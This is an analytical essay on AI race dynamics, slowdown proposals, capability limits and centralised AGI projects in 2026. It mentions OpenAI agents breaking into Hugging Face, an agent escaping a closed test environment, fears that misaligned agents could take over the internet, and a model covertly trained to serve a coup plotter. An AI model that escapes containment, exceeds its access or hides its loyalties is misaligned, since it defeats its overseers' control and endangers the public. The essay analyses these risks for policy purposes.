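Safety work inside the leading AI builders ranks first in case 1, while cheap methods rank first in case 2. If the chance of a state project stays at 10 percent, the ranking changes when the leader's chance of building advanced AI falls below 40 percent.

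An American company outside state control will probably build the first AGI, but this doesn't necessarily favour case 1, because that company could be a follower and the first AGI might be safe. Suppose, leaving states aside, that the leader's system and the follower's each have a 50 percent chance of being unsafe. Because the leader finishes first, it causes two thirds of the disasters. If safety work cuts the leader's risk to 10 percent, the total risk falls from 75 to 55 percent, and the follower causes 82 percent of the remaining disasters. So once safety work succeeds inside the leading companies, the next dollar is better spent on cheap methods.

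The next table gives a rough judgement of how well each strategy would work against each kind of builder, if people carried it out competently.

| Strategy | Leading company | Follower company | Known state project | Secret state project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work inside leaders | Strong if managers cooperate | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Cheap methods | Medium | Medium | Medium for accidents, weak for misuse | Some help with accidents |
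| Home-country law | Strong | Strong at home, weak abroad | Weak | None |
| Verified agreement | Strong if its government signs | Strong if its government signs | Strong if its government signs | Weak if the project is small |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium, from a rival state | Weak if there are many | Medium | Weak |
| Resilience | Medium for misuse | Medium for misuse | Medium for misuse | Medium for misuse |

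Some of these strategies conflict. A company that protects its weights well and spreads its computing over many sites is safer from thieves, but also harder for a rival government to watch or sabotage. Barnett and Scher note that deterrence by sabotage needs security strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let in foreign spies. Any company would find that balance hard to achieve, and one whose security was too weak could lose its model to a follower.

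## Should a careful developer try to stay ahead, or should all slow down?

A careful company can use a lead to make its own systems safer, but it cannot delay everyone else for longer than that lead. The leading companies would gain much more time if they all slowed down. By December 2026 the heads of several American developers had said they wanted this, but they had not agreed where to set a limit or who would enforce it.

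### The case for a careful leader

Anthropic is the best-known company that tries to lead in AI partly to make the whole industry safer. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this strategy a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says the aim is to show that careful practices are possible and give rivals commercial reasons to copy them, not to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. When people join Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few people do this. He adds that a company can have this effect from any position, but has more influence when it leads.

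A lead also gives a company time to act before others have the same abilities. Firefox's developers were among those with early access to Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. They used it to fix more security bugs that month than in all of 2025, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026).

Frontier companies can also give governments evidence that nobody else has. Anthropic has published figures on how much of its research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. It has also begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with roughly the same access as employees.

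Anthropic's May 2026 paper on competition with China applies similar reasoning to countries. It argues that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping chip smuggling, distillation and the use of American chips in overseas data centres. That lead would give democracies time to set rules for AI and more influence when they negotiate with China about safety. If Chinese companies were close behind, American companies would feel pressure to release models without enough testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate.

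The paper also gives evidence that it matters who leads. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. When American government testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures are a fair reason to worry about misuse, but they are weak evidence about which country's models are more likely to escape control. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in restrictions on its Chinese rivals. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from the ChinAI newsletter, accuses the company of treating its beliefs as doctrine and ignoring contrary evidence.

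A larger problem with the argument is that Anthropic could share in an American lead over China without having much of a lead over OpenAI. If the American companies were 18 months ahead of China but within two months of one another, none of them could spend a year on safety without falling behind the others. The national lead would help safety only if they slowed down together.

### The case against

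To stay ahead, a careful company has to keep building the most capable models, which gives its rivals a reason to hurry. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic draws other companies into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to be safer. He thinks that even Anthropic's safety standards are far too low, and that the gain in safety therefore doesn't justify the faster race to superintelligence. He also points out that if a company can influence its rivals from second place, as Amodei says, it has less reason to be first.

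Anthropic's defenders could reply that the race would continue without it. If Anthropic closed, many of its customers and researchers would move to OpenAI and Google, and the industry would lose the company with the highest-scoring safety policy. This reply is persuasive for a company in fourth place but weaker for one whose model has just set a record, because rivals then have to match that model.

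The other objection is that competition makes a company less cautious. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks its record is mixed. Competition has limited the evidence Anthropic supplies, as its cuts to METR's assessment showed.

Anthropic says in its own paper that close competition makes companies less careful. The paper is about Chinese rivals, but a close American rival would put Anthropic under the same pressure. A careful leader is therefore most likely to cut corners when its lead is small, which is also when it has the least time to fix problems.

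### A race in which caution costs speed

The best-known mathematical model of this problem is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from the University of Oxford. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum called µ. Each then chooses a level of safety between 0, meaning no precautions, and 1, meaning complete safety. Its score is:

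score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is its chance of success, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

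Suppose there are two teams, µ is 1.5, enmity is 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. Both choose safety level *s*. One team then considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount, *d*.

- **Gain:** its chance of winning rises by *d* ÷ 1.5. Winning is worth *s* more than losing, so the gain is *s* × *d* ÷ 1.5.
- **Cost:** the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it is now more likely to cause a disaster. The cost is *d* ÷ 2.

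The teams keep lowering their safety as long as the gain is larger than the cost. They stop when the two are equal:

*s* ÷ 1.5 = 1 ÷ 2, so *s* = 0.75

The chance of disaster is therefore 25 percent. With *n* teams, the same reasoning gives *s* = µ ÷ (*e* × *n*), capped at 1. A third team would reduce safety to 0.5 and double the chance of disaster to 50 percent. This supports the objection that a careful newcomer makes the race worse, although the calculation assumes the newcomer has the same motives as the other teams.

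The chance of disaster also depends on what the teams know. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams realise that they can win only by taking risks. With two teams and an enmity of 1, each chooses a safety level equal to half its capability. The winner's capability averages 1, so its safety averages 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent.

If everyone's capability is public, the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.5 and chooses a safety level of 0.5. The follower could match its score only by cutting its own safety to zero, and it would gain nothing because disaster would then be certain. If the leader were any safer, the follower could gain by cutting its own safety enough to overtake it. A leader ahead by 1 could be completely safe, while one ahead by 0.1 would have a 90 percent chance of disaster.

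The table gives the chance of disaster when µ is 1.5.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone's is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

Reducing enmity always helps, because a team that minds less if a rival wins has less reason to take risks. Adding teams usually makes a disaster more likely, but it can make one less likely. If µ is 4, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk of disaster falls from 4.7 percent with two teams to 4.0 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

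The model supports part of Anthropic's argument, since a leader with a large, visible lead has room to be careful. But its teams choose their safety levels only once, so none can slow down and see whether a rival does the same. The modeled race ends when one team wins, so a careless follower can't cause a disaster later. The model also assumes that every precaution slows a team down, although in reality some also improve the product. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce the danger by merging, building trust or agreeing to limits, but they don't model what would make teams keep such an agreement.

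### A race that companies can slow down

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a paper by economists at MIT and Columbia University, examines when two companies would slow down without a government making them. In the paper's model, each company can change its speed at any time, from 0 (a complete pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold represents how much capability the world can handle, given the state of alignment research and how well institutions have prepared. The threshold rises at a constant speed *g*, which is slower than full speed.

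The danger depends on how far the more capable company is above that threshold, a distance called *D*:

hazard = 0, if *D* is zero or less

hazard = λ₀ + φ(*D*), if *D* is more than zero

The hazard is the rate at which disasters happen, such as 10 percent a year. It jumps by λ₀ when a company crosses the threshold, and going further beyond it adds φ(*D*). A company that pauses above the threshold still risks a disaster until safety catches up. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.

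An example with invented numbers can illustrate when restraint is worthwhile. Suppose a company's own progress at full speed raises its profits by 40 percent a year, and its rival's progress at full speed lowers them by 20 percent. Safety advances at half of full speed. For simplicity, the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold.

If both companies race, their profits grow by 20 percent a year until a disaster happens. If both stay at the threshold, they move at half speed and their profits grow by 10 percent a year with no risk. Both therefore do better by racing if the risk of disaster is below 10 percent a year.

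Now suppose one company knows that the other will race whatever happens. Slowing to the threshold would cost it half of its own 40 percent growth. It would accept that only to avoid a hazard of more than 20 percent a year. In general, the two cutoffs are:

lower cutoff = (1 − *g*) × (α − β)

upper cutoff = (1 − *g*) × α

Here α is the growth from a company's own progress and β is the loss from its rival's. When the hazard rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with a constant rate that would give racing the same value.

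Between the cutoffs, racing and restraint are both equilibria, meaning that neither company can do better by changing its behaviour alone. Both companies would prefer restraint, but each will race if it expects the other to. An agreement or a credible public promise could do the most good in this range, because it could change those expectations.

When the leader holds back in this model, the follower keeps going at full speed until it catches up, and then both advance only as fast as safety does. If the leader is already far above the threshold, however, it would have to wait in danger for so long that it prefers to keep racing.

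Faster safety research makes restraint easier. If safety advanced at three quarters of full speed instead of half, the cutoffs in the example would fall to 5 and 10 percent, because companies would give up less growth by staying at the threshold.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. A company that hides its models for six months could go at full speed and gain three months of progress before its rival noticed. In the example, with a hazard of 11 percent a year and future profits discounted by 25 percent a year, restraint can last only if each company learns of the other's progress within about eight months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the delay.

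Armstrong and colleagues found instead that more information usually increases the danger, because the teams in their model act only once. Information about a close rival can therefore only make them take more risks. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can respond to what they see, so each knows that the other would notice if it cheated.

The model has only two companies, and both know exactly how dangerous AI is. In reality, one chief executive may think the hazard is 2 percent a year while another thinks it is 25 percent. The model's safety threshold also rises at the same speed whatever the companies do, so a leader cannot use its head start to improve safety. And the hazard depends only on capability, so a careful company's system is as dangerous as an equally capable system from a careless one. The model is useful for judging whether profit-seeking companies would slow down, but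 not whether a careful company makes a better leader.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing frontier AI. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown on 12 September, days after an Anthropic employee had resigned over safety, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026).

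*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for pacing frontier AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, which alarmed Amodei because he feared that within 6 to 12 months, equally misaligned but more capable agents might take over the entire internet.

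Amodei said that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers have more to study. He thought that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

He proposed that companies first allow embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others followed. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where competition law made this difficult. The United States would also seek an agreement with China while keeping its export controls.

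Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support. Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, who warned that government intervention could mainly protect established companies. That is a real danger, because a limit that keeps every developer at its current level favours whoever is ahead.

OpenAI says that in September it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models, after one of its agents had broken out of a closed test environment. The company said the pause had "a real competitive cost", according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Altman has also briefed his staff on three industry proposals for slowing down, according to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*.

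On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted better security for its model weights and better alignment. As an experiment, Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones.

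Amodei also outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit the pace of progress. One rule would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve later ones.

Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. To pass each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The limits could rise as safety methods improved. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

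### What should a limit measure?

OpenAI wants to base the limits on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. A perplexity of 3 means the model is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among three equally likely options. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called loss. A lower loss means better predictions. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures on 22 November.

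OpenAI measures loss on its own private code, which it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), this loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 when models began solving open mathematics problems. That is a fall in perplexity from about 2.7 to 2.1. The small change shows how hard it would be to choose a limit from the number alone.

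Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool but saw several problems with using it as a limit.

Each company measures loss on different code, so a loss of 0.8 at Anthropic does not mean the same as 0.8 at OpenAI. Loss also doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that comes after pretraining. The Rupture Brief cites Kaplan's figures for GPT-4o and o1, which have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of ability. A limit on loss alone would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning instead, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

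Training compute would be easier for outsiders to check, but it has a similar weakness. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). That is less than a tenth of the limit Aguirre proposed, so some of the world's most capable models would fall well below it. A useful limit would probably have to combine loss, compute and tests of the finished model, with outsiders doing some of the measuring.

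Publishing the figures has already made hidden progress easier to see. Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November. 机器之心 notes that the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best released model.

### Why one company's delay buys so little

The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay will postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the delay. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland says the estimate is probably slightly too low.

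The main reason is that Anthropic has delayed one training run but not its research. Its staff and AI agents can keep testing ideas, improving data and training existing models further. The new model can benefit from what they learn when pretraining starts in January.

Even if Anthropic stopped all its research, its rivals would continue. Suppose company A would build a dangerous system in ten months, company B in eleven and company C in twelve. If only A stops, whether for six weeks or a year, B builds one first and the world gains only one month. If all three stop for six weeks, the world gains six weeks.

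Waiting periods would achieve more, because they apply to every new model. During each wait, a company can still do research with its older models, but the new one starts helping later. The table gives Lifland's median estimates if a company, or the industry, kept to each measure.

| Measure | Delay before AI can fully automate AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
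| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These estimates are very uncertain, and the calculation for the longer wait generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements.

The delay may still be worthwhile, because it has benefits that don't depend on slowing the rest of the world. Better security could stop a thief from taking the next model, and six weeks of alignment work could reveal a serious fault. Anthropic has also shown that a leading company can voluntarily postpone a major training run, which makes it harder for others to say that competition leaves them no choice.

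Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much time would be enough. Amodei hopes that a year or two would greatly reduce the risk. He opposes a complete pause because he thinks it is impractical, would delay AI's benefits and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. Under his plan, if China refused, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing their lead.

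Nobody knows how long alignment will take, but even a year is longer than any American company's lead over the others. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If his more hopeful estimate is right, the American companies would still have to slow down together and would probably use up most of their lead over China. If Lifland is right, they would also need China's agreement.

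## Would one state-run or international project be safer than several companies?

A single project could stop without waiting for its rivals to stop too, which is the main reason for wanting one. But it would leave fewer people able to check whoever ran it, and it might lead China to speed up its own AI work. Whether it would be safer than several companies depends mostly on which danger is greater, an AI that escapes control or a small group that uses AI to take power.

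### Five designs

The simplest design is a national project like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The US government would own it, the president would have the final say, and the security services would guard it. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended such a programme, and in February 2025 the energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). The original project had very little oversight. Its money went through a secret account, and Vice President Harry Truman learned about the bomb only after Roosevelt's death made him president.

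A second design adds allies and companies. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, models it on the F-35 fighter programme. Lockheed Martin builds the aircraft under American leadership, and each ally's contribution affects how early it gets access and which contracts its companies can bid for. In the AI version, the US government would consult its partners and then decide. American agencies would guard the data centres, which would be in the United States. The partnership would begin with one pilot training run. If the pilot went well, the partnership would grow and eventually absorb the remaining projects, because chipmakers would sell their best chips mainly or only to it.

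CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, belongs to its member states, which each have one vote on its council. Its founding convention requires it to publish its results and keep out of military work. An AI laboratory could adopt the same voting system, but it could hardly be as open, because anyone could run a model it published.

Intelsat was founded in 1964 to own a worldwide system of communications satellites, and it gave its members votes according to how much they used the system. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes the rules. The United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes and could never fall below 50.5 percent. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 percent on top of the American share, so at least some European countries had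 to agree. A private American company managed the system and hired others to build the satellites, which covered every continent within five years.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, adapts this to AI. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, and eight other founding countries would share 15 percent. The United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Choosing a model's goals, deploying it or releasing its weights would require two thirds of the votes and two thirds of the founders, so the United States would need another 14.7 percent of the votes, almost as much as the other founders' combined share. Each founder would keep part of the encrypted weights and have access to kill switches in the data centres. Members would ban frontier training anywhere else.

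The fifth design keeps AI in companies. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that people and governments worldwide be able to buy shares in these companies, while the host country regulates them and promises not to seize them. The host country could still stop dangerous development and vet technical staff to prevent spying. The model allows either one company or several.

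Wide ownership would not guarantee wide control, though. In one of Bostrom's examples, each ordinary share carries one vote and each founders' share carries 1,000. If founders' shares made up 1 percent of the total, the founders would have 91 percent of the votes. Bostrom says the numbers are only illustrations and that votes should ideally be widely spread too.

### Race pressure at home and abroad

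A single American project would have no domestic competitors. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) accepts this but argues that the safety gain may be modest. Teams inside the project could still compete, and good regulation could slow several companies down without merging them. Competition also improves safety in some ways, because companies examine their rivals' systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and make safer products if customers can tell the difference.

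A project that pooled all the West's compute could train larger models sooner, extending its lead over China, and could later use that lead to pause development. Forethought doubts that the lead would grow. China might respond by merging its own developers, and might do so faster. The American project could lose time to bureaucracy and miss ideas that independent laboratories would have tried. China might also try to slow it down, perhaps by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

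A project with a longer lead might also not use it to slow down. If a government had set up the project to beat China, stopping would be politically hard when it mattered most. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials in a race could come to accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI because falling behind seemed worse.

Belfield thinks including allies would make the project less frightening to China. China might fear that one American leader would secretly use advanced AI for a surprise attack, but it would be hard to win over several governments and companies in secret. The partners would also need records of training runs and safety tests, and could show China redacted copies. That would help, although China already regards several of the proposed partners, such as Japan and Australia, as part of an American effort to contain it.

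Bostrom would reassure rivals by letting them invest, though he admits that this would not make them give up their own projects at present. The export order of June 2026 gives foreign investors another reason for doubt. It cut off every foreign national from two of Anthropic's models, so foreign investors might own part of a company and still lose access to what it makes.

### Security against theft

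One project has fewer systems to defend than five companies, and it could get the government's help. RAND rates AI security on five levels. According to Belfield, no company in 2024 met the third level, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. To reach the fifth, which is meant to stop a hostile state, a project could have to make staff work in windowless rooms without personal phones, pass background checks and get permission to travel abroad. Belfield expects these measures to slow research and make it harder to recruit and keep staff.

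A single project would also be a more valuable target, and spies would probably go after it earlier. Forethought therefore expects centralisation to protect model weights better against less capable thieves than against China, which has both the skill and a strong motive to steal them. The government could also impose the same security standards on several companies as it would on a single project.

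International projects have more places where secrets can leak. Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project, was a German refugee with British citizenship, though several of the other spies were American. Dividing encrypted weights among governments would protect a stored copy, but running the model requires combining the pieces. A CERN-style laboratory with staff from dozens of countries would be the hardest to protect.

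### Who checks the people in charge?

Forethought objects to a single project mainly because it would concentrate power in three ways. No other company would have both the expertise and a reason to expose wrongdoing. With no rival selling anything similar, the project could keep its best models to itself, leaving everyone else with weaker AI. The president could also supervise one project much more closely than five.

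The worst case for a single project is a coup. Someone inside could train a model to appear loyal to the government while secretly serving one person. If several companies were building advanced AI, outside experts would have comparable models and might detect the secret loyalty, and a plotter would not control all the best systems.

Laws could require the project to sell access or forbid it to lobby politicians. But a company in a competitive market sells access because it needs the money, while a monopoly would do so only because the law required it, and governments can change laws. Forethought found no convincing answer to the question of what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring the checks on it. One partial remedy is to limit the central project to pretraining and safety testing. It would have to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would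 adapt and sell them.

Private control also concentrates power, as Ackerman argues in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026). Gibbons compares AI companies' chief executives to the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, because each can make decisions that might harm millions of people. That is a good argument for more oversight, but a national project would move those decisions from several people to one.

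Bostrom compares how unequally the designs would spread ownership and influence, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same share and 1 if one person has everything. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's shareholdings and 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else. So even a national project that gave every citizen an equal share would spread ownership less equally across the world than the stock market does. The comparison leaves out the danger of a coup, which depends on who can give the AI orders.

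### The reply: fewer actors can stop

When several developers can each build a dangerous system, the least cautious one determines what happens. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* calls this the unilateralist's curse. A single project with a monopoly avoids this problem. MacAskill argues that a project with no close competitor could slow down as AI began to improve itself, when a pause of even a few months could be very valuable. It could also ban especially dangerous uses and protect its model weights more easily.

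MacAskill tentatively considers an international project the best feasible option, whereas Forethought's 2024 paper tentatively considers centralisation harmful. They differ partly because the founding members of MacAskill's proposed project could restrain the US government, and partly over how likely misalignment is to cause a disaster. The 2024 paper puts that likelihood below 10 percent.

Some invented numbers show why that matters. Suppose that with several companies there is a 3 percent chance that someone uses AI to seize lasting power, and that a single project would double this chance but cut the chance of losing control of AI by a fifth. If the chance of losing control with several companies is 10 percent, the two risks add up to 13 percent with several companies and 14 percent with a single project. If it is 40 percent, they add up to 43 and 38 percent. If the two disasters are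 equally bad and do not overlap, the single project is safer whenever the chance of losing control with several companies is above 15 percent.

The 2024 paper also described it as "pretty feasible" to regulate away the worst of the race between companies. Two years later, several chief executives were asking for limits but still had none, so this part of the argument looks weaker.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers ending an international halt by letting one global project cautiously resume work while everyone else remains banned from it. The project would need perhaps unprecedented cooperation and could become powerful compared with any one member state. If the agreement required a particular country to take part before work resumed, that country could prolong the halt by refusing.

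### Reasons for a partnership

Belfield gives three main reasons to include allies and companies. Including them would spread a bill that could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Allies and companies also have things America needs, such as Dutch chipmaking machines, Taiwanese chip factories, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity in Canada, France and Scandinavia. Finally, a leader who has to explain a risky decision to partners is less likely to take it alone.

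Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first for legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, keeping the peace and resisting misuse. It comes second for security, behind the national project, and last for feasibility. The private and national projects tie on total rank.

These rankings depend on the partners having real influence. Under the arrangement Belfield considers most likely, they would have no formal vote, so their strongest threat would be to leave. That threat would matter while the project still needed their money and chips, but much less once a finished AGI was running in American data centres. MacAskill's voting rules and kill switches are meant for that stage, but the US government would have to accept them in advance.

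The table gives a rough judgement of how each design would do if governments carried it out as planned.

| Design | Race at home | Race abroad | Security against theft | Safety work | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National project | Little | Intense | Strongest | Room to pause, few outside checks | Very high |
| Allied partnership | Little, once it absorbs rivals | Fairly intense | Strong | Room to pause, partners can check | High |
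| CERN-style laboratory | Intense, unless members ban other projects | Mild if China joins | Weak | Open to many experts | Low |
| Intelsat-style body | Little | Fairly intense | Strong if split weights work | Founders share decisions on goals | Medium |
| Open investment, several companies | Intense | Fairly intense | Depends on government help | Rivals can check, little room to pause | Fairly low |

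### Safety work under military command

A military would still want safety research on alignment, monitoring and containment to continue, because commanders need systems that follow orders, keep running and resist hackers. But publication, outside testing, open dissent and limits on use would be harder to keep.

The law could prohibit publication. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapons is "born secret", or classified as soon as it exists, even if a private scientist discovers it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) suggests that a similar system could cover dangerous AI research done outside government. Safety researchers elsewhere would then lose access to results from the most capable models. But a military can choose to share safety methods. In 1962 a Pentagon official publicly described the coded locks on American nuclear weapons, partly so that the Soviet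 Union would adopt them.

Independent testers such as METR would need security clearances and permission to report what they found. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes replacing them with internal checks. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, after each large increase in compute, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. A separate group would estimate the chance of catastrophe, and a board of technical experts could forbid a training run. Congress would have to give the board that power and protect its members from being dismissed for stopping a project the president wanted.

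Urgent warnings could be sent through a system like CRITIC, the American system for sending critical intelligence to the president. In its first year, beginning in 1959, CRITIC cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A fast channel would help only if the people receiving the warnings were willing to act.

Staff who disagreed could resign but could not explain why in public. In July 1945, 70 Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago signed a petition asking Truman to limit the use of the atomic bomb. Officials delayed the petition, and Truman never saw it. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants a dissent procedure that must settle each complaint, with a representative who speaks for employees and keeps their names secret. Stronger whistleblower laws would protect people who use the procedure.

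A state-run project would keep some rules against harmful use. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, so its military could accept a model with no knowledge of how to make them. It would be much less likely to accept a model that refuses to plan cyberattacks or choose targets, as its dispute with Anthropic suggests. The project would probably also keep rules requiring permission for actions, because commanders want to know who authorised them.

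Secrecy can also prolong mistakes about a rival. Belfield says that secrecy contributed to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. A secret AI project could rush because of a similar mistake, and outside experts would not know enough to correct it.

### If three American developers merged

Suppose OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic became one company. Similar ideas have come up before. OpenAI's 2018 charter promised to stop competing with a careful project that was close to AGI and help it instead. According to Dubach, OpenAI's board proposed a merger with Anthropic in November 2023, during the crisis over Sam Altman's dismissal, and Amodei declined.

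At the end of 2025 the three companies had about 4.5 million H100-equivalents between them, 2.6 times as many as OpenAI alone. If a leading developer's compute grows fourfold each year, the merger would be equivalent to about eight months of growth. The real gain would be smaller, because many of the chips serve customers and the fleet mixes Nvidia, Google and Amazon designs that do not easily work together on one training run. Combining three research organisations would also take time.

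China might gain more than the United States from merging its AI developers into one project. Chinese companies owned about a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If the largest developer had a quarter of them, the merged project would have four times that developer's compute, an increase equal to a full year of compute growth. China would still have far fewer chips than the United States, but the American lead could shrink.

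The merger could be useful even if the lead over China stayed the same. If all three developers were seven months ahead of China and within weeks of one another, a merged company could stop for six months and stay ahead, as long as Meta and SpaceXAI were also at least six months behind. None of the three could do that alone. But regulators would have to allow the merger, and if they were willing to do that, they could instead let the three companies agree on a pause.

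A merger's effect on secrecy is harder to predict. Anthropic removed evidence from METR's assessment because that evidence might have helped competitors, and a merged company would have less reason to do so. But it would also have less need to release its best models or prove that they were safe. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models before release, and a merger would end that check. If three independent teams each had a 50 percent chance of finding a hidden fault that all their models shared, at least one would find it 88 percent of the time. A merged team would have to be much better than any of the three to match that.

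A single project would be easier to halt than several companies. If three companies each had an independent 90 percent chance of stopping, all three would stop only 73 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for one equally cautious merged company. According to Dawn, Anthropic said in June 2026 that a meaningful pause requires several well-resourced developers to agree, as well as rules about what starts and ends the pause and who oversees it. A merger would secure most of that agreement, but the rules would still have to be written.

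A merger would also let one board decide how fast AI advances. OpenAI has argued that no single company should decide this and that democratic governments should set the rules, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. If the merged company became a national project, the president could order a halt or overrule the board's decision to halt. Under MacAskill's plan, Washington would have enough votes to order a halt alone, and if it refused, the other founders could use the kill switches. Under Bostrom's plan, the company's board could stop work on its own, and the host government could force it to stop.
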